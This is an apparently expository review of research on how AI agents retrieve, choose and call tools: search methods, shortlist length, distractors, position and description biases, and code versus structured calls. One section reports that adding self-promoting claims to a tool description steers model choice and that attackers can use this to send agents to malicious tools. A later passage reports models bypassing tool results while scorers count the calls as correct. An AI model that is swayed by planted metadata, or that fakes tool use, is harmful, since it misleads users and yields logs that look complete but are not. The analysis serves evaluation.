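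This conclusion may not hold for large libraries. The 327 sessions repeated 30 workflows, and search had only 100 tools to rank. ToolRet has 44,453 tools and no agent that could split the request badly, yet the same system failed to return a complete set for 54.8% of requests.

### Ways to improve the search

Tang and colleagues address uneven documentation by **separating the fields**. A language model rewrites each definition into four parts: a description, the parameters, the expected response and some example requests. It also rewrites the user's request into matching parts, after looking at 20 tool descriptions from a quick keyword search so that it uses the library's vocabulary. The program then compares each part of the request q with the same part of the tool t and adds up the results:

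score(q, t) = Σ w_f × s_f(q, t) + b − P(q, t)

Here s_f is the similarity for field f, w_f is a weight that the system learns from example requests, and b is a constant. P is a penalty for parameters that the request doesn't seem to supply. For the podcast request, an example about cleaning up a noisy meeting recording helped move the right tool from 24th place to first.

On a mixed library of 20,476 tools, the method raised recall in the top ten from 47.8% to 68.1% with one embedding model and from 48.6% to 66.3% with BM25. The gain depends on comparing the fields separately, not just on rewriting the text. On one of the datasets, rewriting both the definitions and the requests but still comparing them as whole texts lowered a small embedding model's ranking score from 71 to 59. Comparing the fields separately raised it to 85, even with equal weights. However, Tang and colleagues didn't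 report completeness, and they left out ToolRet because some of its documentation is ambiguous or of low quality, which may well be true of real libraries too.

**Hybrid search** combines keyword and embedding rankings, so each can catch tools the other misses. Arcade's system does this and then adds **reranking**, in which a second model reads the request with each leading candidate and reorders them. Reranking is too slow for a whole library but quick for a short list, taking a median of 62 milliseconds in Arcade's system. Arcade trained both its embedding model and its reranker on tool requests. Its 45.2% score is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes.

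A reranker can also make results worse. When Shi and colleagues applied MonoT5, a reranker trained on web search, to NV-Embed-v1's results, the ranking score fell from 33.8 to 28.9. In *MagicSelector*, a reranker trained on tools raised completeness from 53.7% to 58.9%. Reranking can only promote tools that the initial search has found, but these often include tools that missed the shortlist. In Zhang's AppWorld test, 58% of the tools missing from COLT's top 16 ranked between 17th and 50th.

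**Splitting a request** into subtasks and searching for each one should help when the request spans several domains. Zhu and colleagues found that it raised a small embedding model's ranking score by 12.6 points, but they treat this as an upper limit because the language model that did the splitting had seen the right tools' documentation. The gains are smaller without that help. Zhang's version raised completeness from 12.9% to 16.9% for requests that need four or more tools, and splitting added only 0.3 points to MagicSelector's final score on ToolRet.

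An agent can also **search again during the task**, once the result of one call shows what it needs next. AnyTool searches repeatedly too, but only before the task begins. It found complete sets of tools for 30.1% of the AppWorld requests, compared with at most 9.6% for methods that had no training on AppWorld and made no more than one language-model call. AnyTool needed a median of 31 language-model calls and about five minutes per request. COLT found complete sets for 32.8% of requests without any language-model calls, but it had trained on 90 labelled requests for the same library.

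Even a few extra searches can add more text than a shortlist saves. Compared with a fixed list of 100 tools, Arcade's system cut the text sent to the model by a median of 28% in Codex workflows with one search, but increased it by 32% in those with three. The agent must also detect that it lacks a tool before it searches again, which may not happen until late in a long task.

### How long should the shortlist be?

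Repantis and colleagues at Meta, who proposed Bits-over-Random, also tested whether a shortlist should vary in length. They trained a small program to go down the ranked tools one at a time and decide after each whether to stop, using Bits-over-Random as the reward. Easy requests should then get shorter lists than difficult ones.

They compared this adaptive list with a fixed list of five tools on 600 test requests from ToolBench, a collection of web APIs. The fixed list included the right tool for 64.7% of requests. The adaptive list, which averaged 4.4 tools, included it for 61.9%. The library has 3,251 tools, but each search covered only 50 candidates, which always included the right one. Both percentages would be the same or lower if the search covered the full library.

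The right tool ranked sixth or lower for 212 of the 600 requests. Repantis and colleagues emphasise that the fixed list found none of these tools, which is true by definition because the list holds only five. The adaptive list found the right tool for about 13 (16.7%) of the 76 requests where it ranked between 6th and 20th, and for almost none of the 136 where it ranked lower. But because the adaptive list sometimes stopped too early, it missed the right tool for about 30 requests that the fixed list had covered, where the tool ranked between second and fifth. A fixed list of 20 would have included the right tool for 77.3% of all requests.

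Repantis and colleagues also tried adaptive lists in the experiment whose results for lists of one and five tools appeared earlier. The library held 370 functions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick exactly one tool for each of 120 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

| Shortlist | Right tool shown | Right tool chosen when shown | Right tool chosen overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
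| Always five tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |

Repantis and colleagues highlight the adaptive list's score of 93.1% against the fixed list's 87.1%. Both figures count only requests for which the shortlist included the right tool, and those requests differed between the two lists. The adaptive list left out the right tool more often when that tool ranked below first, so its score excluded more of these harder requests. Over all requests, the fixed list did slightly better, by 73.3% to 71.7%, a difference of two requests out of 120.

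The trade-off is clearer in the 23 requests whose right tool ranked between second and fifth. With five tools, Claude always had the right one available and chose it 60.9% of the time. The adaptive list included the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests. Claude chose it in 76.8% of those cases, or about 48% of all 23 requests. Fewer distractors may have helped Claude choose, but not enough to make up for the missing tools.

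An adaptive list also needs a search with reliable scores. When Repantis and colleagues used BM25 on a collection with uninformative tool names, the program went through an average of 81 of the 100 candidates before stopping. With embedding search on the same collection, it stopped after about two.

### Incomplete labels

Retrieval scores can be too low when a collection labels only one of several suitable tools as correct. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a request for historical events on a particular date. The labelled answer is `QueryHistoryToday`, so four other tools that appear to do the same job count as misses.

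To measure how common this is, they used language models to look for substitutes in a version of ToolRet with fuller documentation. They broke 7,360 requests into subtasks that need one tool each and found at least one unlabelled equivalent for 67.9% of them. Crediting these equivalents raised the ranking scores of eight search methods by an average of 6.5 points. Scores could only go up because the original answers still counted. The size of the increase therefore depends on whether the substitutes work.

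The new labels also reduced the measured gain from training search models on tools, from 6.4 points to 4.5 for a small model and from 7.2 to 3.8 for a larger one. Some of the original gain came from the models learning which of several equivalent tools the collection happened to label as correct.

Shi and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that similar tools often differ in ways that matter. For a request to search for news in Chinese, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without. As the historical-events example shows, it is hard to tell from descriptions whether two tools are equivalent. The names of `QueryHistoryToday` and one of its supposed equivalents, "Get Historical Events of Today", suggest that they may cover only the current date. If so, neither would satisfy a request about another day. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge equivalence from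 the documentation and didn't run the tools to check each match. But they found that agents completed more ToolBench tasks with the substitutes than with the official tools, which suggests that many of the substitutes are usable.

Missing labels may affect the Meta results too. The library of 370 functions includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, but the test counts only one function as right for each request. Some of Claude's choices that were marked wrong may therefore have been valid.

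### Finding a tool is not the same as using it

A retriever can get full marks for finding a tool whose server is down, whose description is out of date, or which the user has no permission to use, because a retrieval test never calls the tool. In one check with agents, Shi and colleagues replaced ToolBench's official tool sets with the results of an embedding search, and GPT-3.5's success rate on one part of the benchmark fell from 62.0% to 50.6%. Poor search therefore causes some failures, but the model failed on 38% of tasks even with the official tools.

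Arcade's Codex sessions show a similar gap with a much newer model. The agent completed 276 of 327 sessions with search and 273 with the fixed list. Search can't have caused the 54 failures with the fixed list, because the model had all 100 tools in front of it from the start.

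## Experiments on choosing among the tools shown

Retrieval tests check whether the right tool reaches the shortlist. To study how a model then chooses from the shortlist, researchers write the list themselves and include the right tool. They can then add distractors, reword a definition or reorder the list, and see whether the model's choice changes. Some of these experiments have only one right tool, while others include several that would do the job equally well, to find out what makes a model prefer one of them.

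### Maths problems with added distractors

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, built a test from MATH, a standard collection of maths problems with step-by-step solutions. They turned the solution steps into 12,369 small Python tools and kept 7,699 problems. Models see each tool's name, description and parameters but not its code. They attempt the problems with only the right tools, with the right tools plus distractors, and with distractors alone.

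The table gives results with five distractors from the same branch of maths. The last column shows how often each model called any tool at all, with the three conditions in the same order.

| Model | Right tools only | Right tools plus distractors | Distractors only | Problems with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 3.9%, 5.1%, 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 5.4%, 18.9%, 17.6% |
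| Claude 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 65.6%, 67.8%, 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 89.1%, 75.6%, 69.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% | 86.4%, 86.2%, 67.2% |

The three strongest models lost at most 0.6 points, even when the list contained none of the right tools. This is weak evidence of how well they choose tools, because they could solve nearly all the problems without any. GPT-5 called a tool on fewer than 4% of problems when the list contained only the right tools.

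Claude's results are more useful because it called tools on about two-thirds of the problems when the right tools were available. On those problems, it answered 97.9% correctly without distractors and 96.5% with them. When it had only distractors, it called a tool on 15.2% of problems, which suggests it identified most distractors as unsuitable.

GPT-5 may avoid unnecessary tool calls only in maths. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models tasks that they could do unaided, such as translating or summarising a text. When asked beforehand whether it needed a tool, GPT-5 correctly answered no for 94% of these tasks, but when it was free to act, it used no tool on only 59%.

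GPT-4o-mini relied on tools in the maths test. Its accuracy fell by 2.6 points when Choi and colleagues added distractors and by another 5.5 points when they removed the correct tools. These drops are approximate because the paper's figures for the model are inconsistent. With distractors alone, GPT-4o-mini was right on 40.8% of the problems where it called a tool and 39.7% of those where it didn't, so its overall accuracy can't have been the reported 49.8%. Qwen2.5-7B's figures for the same condition are inconsistent in the same way.

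Choi and colleagues also varied how many distractors they added, from 5 to 50, and how similar these were to the right tools. The distractors came from other branches of maths at the lowest of five similarity levels and shared keywords with the right tools at the highest. Neither the number nor the similarity had much effect on GPT-4o-mini. With the most similar distractors, it solved 78% of four-step problems when there were 5 distractors and 85% when there were 50.

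The effect of distractor similarity varied by model. The study took the problems each model solved with only the right tools and measured the share it still solved after distractors were added. For GPT-4o-mini, that share stayed at about 90% at every level of similarity. From the least to the most similar distractors, it fell from 94% to 87% for Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 66% to 73% for Llama 3-8B. The measure leaves out problems that a model solved only when distractors were present. Qwen solved slightly more problems overall with the five distractors than without them, so some of the apparent losses may just be variation between runs.

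Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors do the most harm on problems with many steps, but the evidence for the longest problems is thin. GPT-4o-mini's scores on problems with eight or more steps are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the test included only seven such problems.

### Related, premature and risky tools

In a task with several steps, a tool can be needed at a later step but be the wrong choice at the current one. Suresh Babu and Iyer (2026) tested this in *ToolChoiceConfusion* with 102 calendar, email and file tasks and a library of 100 simulated tools. In one task, a user asks the agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent should first call `search_events` to get the event's identifier and then call `update_event` to change the time.

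The library contains several kinds of distractor for a task like this:

- **Related but wrong:** `create_event` would add a second appointment instead of moving the first.
- **Premature:** `update_event` is right for the second step, but the agent can't use it until it has the identifier.
- **Near-duplicate:** in the email tasks, `search_emails` competes with `search_email_ids`.
- **Risky:** `delete_event`, `send_email` and `share_file` have effects that may be hard to undo.
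- **Unrelated:** other tools handle payments, security, databases and so on.

Suresh Babu and Iyer propose a filter that removes such distractors before the model sees the list. Each tool i has a contract that lists the information it requires, Rᵢ, and the information it produces, Eᵢ. The tool can run when s, the set of information the agent already has, contains everything in Rᵢ. Running the tool adds Eᵢ to s. The filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that leads from s to the goal and shows the model only the first tool in that sequence.

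In the dentist appointment example, the agent starts with a date, a description of the event and a new time, but not the event's identifier. Only `search_events` produces the identifier, so the model is shown only that tool. Once it has the identifier, it is shown only `update_event`.

The table compares this filter with five other ways of making the list, with results averaged over four models. A "wrong call" is any call that differs from the next call in the intended sequence.

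| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole library | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Top five by keyword | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Top ten by keyword | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| All tools in the shortest sequence | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Next tool in the shortest sequence | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

The planning program chooses the tool, using contracts that the researchers supplied, and leaves the model with a list of one. The filter's 99% therefore doesn't show that models choose well from a short list. The method also needs a clear goal and an accurate record of what the agent knows, as Suresh Babu and Iyer acknowledge, and an open-ended request may provide neither.

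The fourth row is more surprising because the models completed fewer tasks than with all 100 tools, even though the right next tool was always among the 5.7 shown, since it can always run. A shorter list therefore isn't always easier. One possible reason is that this filter hides the tools for later steps. If `update_event` is hidden, a model may not get the identifier that tool needs, and may instead use `create_event` because it seems to be the only way to put an appointment at 4 PM.

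Many of the "wrong" calls did no harm. With the full library, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task despite averaging 1.10 wrong calls per task. Some may have been reasonable detours, such as reading an event before changing it. Premature actions, such as sending, deleting or updating something too early, were rare. With the full library, the models averaged about three per hundred tasks, most of them by Nova 2 Lite.

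The filter also helped some models much more than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with the whole library of 100 tools and 94% with the filter, and Nova 2 Pro Preview went from 83% to 100%. Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task without the filter, so the test is too easy to show whether today's stronger models would benefit from one.

### How many tools are too many?

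Anthropic's documentation still includes the warning mentioned earlier about having more than 30 to 50 tools. This version of the documentation covers Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. It gives no data for the threshold and applies it to every model, although models have become much better at choosing among tools.

Anthropic published its best-known figures in November 2025, in *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*. In its internal tests on MCP tools, letting the model search for tools instead of loading them all raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Search removed about half of Opus 4's errors and 42% of Opus 4.5's. But Opus 4.5 did better with every tool loaded than Opus 4 did with search, so switching to the newer model raised accuracy more than adding search to the older one.

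Anthropic doesn't say how many tools or tasks these tests included. Search also made the prompt much shorter, which may explain part of the gain. Anthropic says wrong choices are especially common among tools with similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

In October 2026, Kher, DK and colleagues at Microsoft published *TRACER*, which combined customer-service tasks for a shop and a telecoms company and added synthetic tools to make a library of 128 easily confused tools. At each step, they gave the model the correct calls so far and asked it for the next one. GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 57.2% of the time with all 128 on the list and 61.9% with a shortlist of five. The shortlist led to better choices in 21 of the 24 combinations of four models and six sets of tasks.

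The gain comes partly from removing distractors and partly from information that the shortlist gives the model and the full library doesn't. The system that makes the shortlist has records of earlier successful runs. It looks up which tools agents called next after the same sequence of calls, and it compares the current conversation with the earlier ones.

Lengthening the shortlist shows the harm from distractors more clearly. When Kher and colleagues showed models the top ten tools instead of the top five, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.0%, and GPT-5.4 mini's from 58.5% to 55.6%. The longer list included every tool on the shorter one, so it contained the right tool at least as often. But the extra tools also made the choice harder, and this outweighed the benefit of including the right tool more often.

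Better choices at each step didn't lead to more completed tasks. When GPT-5.4 worked through whole requests using its own choices, it succeeded 58.3% of the time with shortlists and 58.2% with the full library. These shortlists were longer than those in the step-by-step test, at about 30 tools, which may explain part of the difference in results. An agent working by itself can also recover from a wrong choice, or reach the goal by a route that counts as wrong in the step-by-step test. In the Codex sessions described earlier, success rates were also almost equal with search and with a fixed list of 100 tools.

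Larger lists can still reduce performance. Repantis and colleagues cite an earlier study, RAG-MCP, that found a clear decline in performance as the number of MCP tools grew from 1 to 11,100. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a whole-task benchmark, reports lower success for several models as the number of irrelevant tools rises. But no single threshold for list size fits these results. Two models completed every task with the 100 tools in Suresh Babu and Iyer's study, while GPT-5.4 mini lost three points when a list of five confusable tools grew to ten.

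### Does the model overlook the right tool?

Overlooking the right tool's definition seems to explain few of a model's wrong choices from a long list. Chen (2026), in *Looking Is Not Picking*, measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its prompt as it writes. In failed cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, the model gave the most attention to the right tool 80% of the time, compared with 21% expected by chance. The right tool received too little attention in only 10% of the failures.

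Moving the right tool's definition within the prompt or repeating it fixed at most 23% of the failures, while altering the model's internal calculations fixed between 59% and 91%. Chen also built a version that doesn't need to be given the right answer and uses the attention given to each tool to guide the choice. It raised accuracy by 11.9 points on the leaderboard's tasks and 14.9 on another test, Seal-Tools.

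Attention to a definition doesn't prove that a model has understood it, and the method requires access to the model's internals. Still, the results suggest that many errors come from comparing tools rather than overlooking one in a crowded prompt. Shortening the list would help with such errors only if it removed the tool that the model confuses with the right one.

### Choosing between identical tools

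When two tools do the same thing, their order on the list can decide which one a model calls. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, tested models on requests from the Berkeley leaderboard that need one tool, supplying two copies of that tool. The copies differed only in a "1" or "2" at the end of the name. GPT-4.1 made a correct call to the first copy for 80.2% of requests and to the second for 13.6%, sometimes calling both. Qwen2.5-7B never made a correct call to the second.

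Faghih and colleagues then edited the description of one copy and tested both orders. The table shows how many correct calls the edited copy received for each correct call to the original.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and that models should call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Says the tool is actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
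| Gives an example of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Names Google as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claims more than 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Combining several edits raised the ratio to more than 11 for both models. Simply claiming that the tool was the most effective also worked across a wider group of ten models, which correctly called the edited copy for 81.8% of requests and the original for 7.3%. Only the example contains information about how to use the tool, and it had one of the smaller effects on GPT-4.1.

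*BIASBUSTERS* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested real web APIs from different providers, whereas the experiments above used artificial copies. It used ten groups of five APIs that do the same job, such as weather forecasting or translation, and 100 requests written for each group. Seven models answered each request five times, with the list rotated so that every API appeared once in each position.

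If a model had no preference, it would choose each of the five APIs a fifth of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measure bias as the distance from that even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to API i. They calculate the same distance for positions on the list and average the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

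These numbers indicate nearly complete fixation, although they look moderate. A model that always chose the same API would score 0.8 for APIs and 0 for positions, since rotation puts that API in every position equally often. A model that always took the first tool would get the reverse scores, so both models would average 0.4.

The models tended to rely on position when no API stood out, and different models mostly favoured the same APIs. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely an API's description matched the request in meaning, but seven features, including this one, together explained less than 40% of the variation. After Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B extra training on text full of references to one API, the model chose that API for 12.8% of requests, up from 0.6%. Familiarity from training may therefore explain some preferences that the APIs' definitions don't.

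### Which part of a definition matters most?

Real tools usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference caused a model to choose one over another. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, changed one metadata field at a time. They started from public records of 367,174 MCP tools, in which tools with the same function often take different parameters. Among 169 tools called `send_email`, they found 78 different sets of parameters.

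The experiment used five tasks, each with 50 requests, and five models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. Each trial presented a model with two, three or five tools that differed in only one of four fields: the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema. The table shows the schema changes.

| Task | Common form | Alternative |
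|---|---|---|
| Send an email | `to` | `recipient_id` |
| Get the weather | `location` | `input` |
| Create an issue | `owner`, `repo` and others as separate fields | One field, `params_dict`, that holds them all |
| Place an order | `customer_id` and others as separate fields | One field, `create_order_requests` |
| Create a pull request | `owner` and `repo` | `repository` |

Since position also affects the choice, Li and colleagues used a statistical model called a conditional logit to separate the two effects. It gives each tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

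P(tool i chosen) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the common form of the field and 0 if it has the alternative. For descriptions, 1 means the fuller version. β measures the effect of that form on the model's choice, and γᵢ measures the effect of the tool's position on the list. The denominator sums the scores of all the tools so that the probabilities total 1. If two tools are in equally good positions, the model is exp(β) times as likely to choose the one with the common form, so a β of 0 means no preference and a β of 1 means odds of 2.7 to 1.

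The schema had the largest and most consistent effect. Its median β was 3.82 among the estimates that were clearly different from zero, or odds of about 46 to 1. The median for server names was 1.48, or about 4 to 1. Models generally preferred separate fields to a single field that holds everything. They also tended to prefer descriptions that explain the parameters. Tool names rarely mattered.

When the tools differed only by name, models often chose by position. In the issue-creation task, four of the five models took the first tool from lists of three in 79% to 96% of trials. In the order task, which had two tools, all five took the first in at least 92% of trials. If a model always takes the first tool, its choices contain no information about the field, so a β near zero in the conditional logit doesn't show that the field has no effect.

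Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and structure, while Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the text that describes each parameter. This difference may explain why the schema had an effect in Li and colleagues' study, although in the earlier study scrambling the parameters changed choices least and scrambling the descriptions changed them more. A model probably doesn't need an explanation of `to`, but a field called `recipient_id` suggests that the tool takes a different kind of input.

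Further tests support that explanation. When Li and colleagues renamed `to` as `recipient_id` in one of two otherwise identical tools, the models chose the renamed tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the new name was `receiver`, the models chose the renamed tool in 35% to 51% of trials. The requests never contained the word "receiver", so the models weren't just matching words. They had an email address and may have treated `recipient_id` as calling for something else, such as an account number. Adding the same field descriptions to both tools removed the drop.

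The wording of a request also affected the models' choices. When a request named a repository's owner and the repository separately, all five models preferred separate `owner` and `repo` fields. When it gave them as one path, such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`, the preference weakened in every model, and Qwen switched to the single `repository` field.

These results come from single requests that a language model wrote, and the tools never ran. Li and colleagues also turned off extended reasoning where they could, so the models had less chance to compare the tools than they might in normal use.

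### When is a preference an error?

A preference for one tool doesn't harm the user if the tools are interchangeable. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 called at least one tool correctly for 81.0% of requests when the two descriptions were identical, and for 78.9% when one included a claim that its tool was the most effective. Adding this claim greatly changed which of the two tools the model used but had little effect on whether the call was correct.

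Some preferences are also reasonable given the information the model is given. If a user supplies an email address, a `to` field is a safer choice than a `recipient_id` field when nothing explains what the identifier is. Counting this choice as a mistake would be unfair, since the developer can fix the problem by describing the field.

A model's preference for one tool is an error only when it overrides something the user needs. Li and colleagues tested this with two email tools, only one of which had a field for copying in another person. When the request involved copying someone in, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. Otherwise, they chose the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials.

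But when the tool with the copy field also used `recipient_id` instead of `to`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of the trials that asked for a copy. In the rest, their usual preference for `to` led them to choose a tool that couldn't send one.

Definitions can also omit differences that matter. Suppose a library has two creatinine clearance calculators, one that takes weight in kilograms and another that takes it in pounds, and neither definition states the unit. For the 72 kg man in the earlier example, the first returns 70 mL/min. The second treats 72 as pounds and returns 32 mL/min. If the model picks whichever tool is listed first, the result depends on the order of the list, and neither tool reports an error. Definitions may also omit differences in price, speed and reliability.

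**Preferences can distort test scores.** If a benchmark accepts only one of two equivalent tools, a model that always picks the first one listed will get full marks or none, depending on the order. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing with the tools in several orders.

Order may also matter when a search produces the list, because search results usually start with the closest match. A preference for the first tool would help when the search ranks the right tool first and hurt when it ranks the right tool lower.

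Sellers can exploit these preferences to win more calls, and attackers can use them to steer agents towards malicious tools.

Blankenstein and colleagues suggest asking a smaller model which tools can handle the request and then picking one of those at random. Of the tools their Qwen3-14B filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, but it missed about 11% of the suitable tools and identified the full set for 69% of requests. Random choice greatly reduced GPT-4.1 mini's bias, and it spreads calls more fairly among providers, but it gives a slow or unreliable service the same chance as a good one. Where the tools differ in quality, a developer would do better to rank them by measured performance.

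## Experiments on calling tools with code and retrying after errors

Once the model has chosen a tool, it still has to call it correctly. The format of the call affects what can go wrong and whether a mistake produces an error message. Suppose a user asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side is that circumference. With structured calls, the model writes the first call, waits for the result, and copies it into the second:

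```
{"name": "circumference", "arguments": {"radius": 7}}
{"name": "square_perimeter", "arguments": {"side": 43.98}}
```

With a code call, it writes one short program:

```
side = circumference(radius=7)
print(square_perimeter(side=side))
```

The program passes the full value from one tool to the next, so the model can't miscopy it, and the task takes one turn instead of two. But the model never receives the 43.98, so it can't detect an absurd result from the first tool.

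The case for calling tools with code goes back to CodeAct (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which had models act by writing Python instead of JSON. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) credit CodeAct with up to 20% higher success and 30% fewer turns on tasks that need several tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Yang, Yu and Desell in which restricting coding agents to code changed pass rates by less than three points.

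### Code calls against structured calls

In August 2026, Patel and colleagues at the consultancy PwC tested 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 309 items from BFCL v4, the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each model answered once with structured calls and once with a Python script, and a program checked whether the model had called the right functions with the right arguments.

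Code matched or beat structured calls for 11 of the 14 models. The largest gains were 10.6 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Several other gains were one to three points, within the margin of error of about four points on each score. The other three models did much worse with code: GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini from 79.3% to 55.0%.

Patel and colleagues trace these losses mostly to the models writing the two characters `\n` where the script needed a real line break, so Python couldn't parse any script longer than a line. The researchers call the three models "older", but GPT-5.4 mini was released in March 2026, after GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which didn't have the problem. The problem also seems to depend on the set-up, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini both scored above 80% with code on a separate test of chained calls, where nearly every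 script needs several lines.

The newer GPT models also had more room to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with structured calls, almost ten points below GPT-4o. Calling tools with code raised its score to 82.8%, about what GPT-4o scored with structured calls.

The table averages the per-model results from the main test and the smaller follow-up tests, first for all 14 models and then without the three that had trouble with line breaks.

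| Test | Tasks | All 14: structured | All 14: code | Other 11: structured | Other 11: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 82.3% |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 87.6% | 89.7% |
| 7 to 48 separate calls at once | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Only the relevant tools shown | 31 | 83.6% | 72.6% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| 128 tools shown | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 79.5% |

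The last two rows matter most for agents with large libraries. Patel and colleagues emphasise that adding unrelated tools lowered the structured score by 2.3 points and raised the code score by 5.5. But code started from a much lower score, and structured calls still scored slightly higher with 128 tools listed. The test had only 31 tasks, too few to show that either format works better when the prompt lists many tools.

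Code has a clearer advantage when a task needs a very large number of calls, because a program can use a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every structured call correctly on tasks with up to 70 calls, but its accuracy dropped to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, it made all 100 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in either format, so the limit isn't inherent in structured calls.

### When the model supplies a result itself

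The tools in these tests were stand-ins that returned the arguments they received. A call to `circumference(radius=7)` returned the radius, not 43.98, so a program that passed the result on would have given the next tool the wrong input. In a worked example from Patel and colleagues, the model got around this by doing the calculation itself. With the names shortened, its script was:

```
first = circumference(radius=7)
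side = 2 * math.pi * 7
second = square_perimeter(side=side)
```

The script calls the first tool but doesn't use its result. The scoring program counts this as correct because both calls have the expected arguments.

This is harmless when the model knows the formula but dangerous when the tool looks something up. Suppose the doctor's agent writes a script that fetches the man's latest creatinine from the laboratory but then calls the clearance calculator with 1.0, a value the model took from an older note. If the laboratory tool returned 2.0, his clearance is 35 mL/min, but the script reports 70. The script called the right tools in the right order and raised no exception, and a log of its calls would look complete.

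Patel and colleagues saw a similar shortcut when they asked models which countries in a list had the largest populations. The models often answered from memory without running the lookups, and the scoring program accepted the answers.

Calling tools with code raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on chained tasks from 80.8% to 96.2%, and Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for code on chains of 12 or more calls. These figures measure how well a model writes arguments, including values it worked out itself, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the figures may not apply where one tool's output affects the next call. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.5% to 73.1% on the same tasks, despite the claim in the paper's analysis that every Anthropic model matched or improved on its structured score in all the follow-up tests.

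Developers can check for this shortcut before running a script by looking for tool results that no later line uses or prints. The check would miss a script that prints the real value but uses a different one in its calculations.

### Repairing code that fails

A broken line break raises a syntax error, and a retry loop might well have fixed it. But Patel and colleagues ended each attempt after the first script, so the models never received the error.

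GPT-4o did much better with code when it could fix its errors. *GeoJSON Agents* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two agents for analysing map data, both built on the same version of GPT-4o that Patel and colleagues used. One agent chose from 40 predefined functions. The other wrote Python and could revise and rerun its code up to five times if it raised an exception. On 70 tasks, the code agent succeeded on 68 (97.14%) and the function-calling agent on 60 (85.71%). The gap was widest on the ten hardest tasks, where the code agent solved nine and the function-calling agent solved six.

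Repairs are only one possible reason for the gap. The code agent could use any operation in Python's mapping libraries, while the other agent couldn't complete a task that its 40 functions didn't cover. Planning and prompting mattered too, since GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, with its own code interpreter, solved only 34 of the 70 tasks.

The scoring was also generous, since Luo and colleagues ran each task up to five times and counted it as solved if any run succeeded. They inspected the output files by hand, partly by loading them into mapping software. A user who ran the agent once and didn't inspect the output might accept a wrong map.

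### What an error message can and cannot reveal

When Python code raises an exception, the interpreter prints a traceback with the error type and the line where the program stopped. The table shows what would happen with different mistakes in the clearance calculation, for which the right answer is 70 mL/min.

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| A bracket is missing | Syntax error with the line number |
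| The tool's name is misspelt | Name error that quotes the unknown name |
| The weight is missing | Type error that names the missing argument |
| The weight is the text "72 kg" | Type error at the division |
| The weight is in pounds | 154 mL/min |
| Age and weight are swapped | 66 mL/min |
| The creatinine comes from the wrong column, which holds 0.8 | 88 mL/min |
| The model chose the CKD-EPI calculator | 81 mL/min per 1.73 m² |

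Python detects the first four mistakes because it can't carry out the instructions. The last four mistakes are valid instructions, and Python can't detect them because the program doesn't specify that the doctor wanted kilograms, this month's blood test or the Cockcroft-Gault formula.

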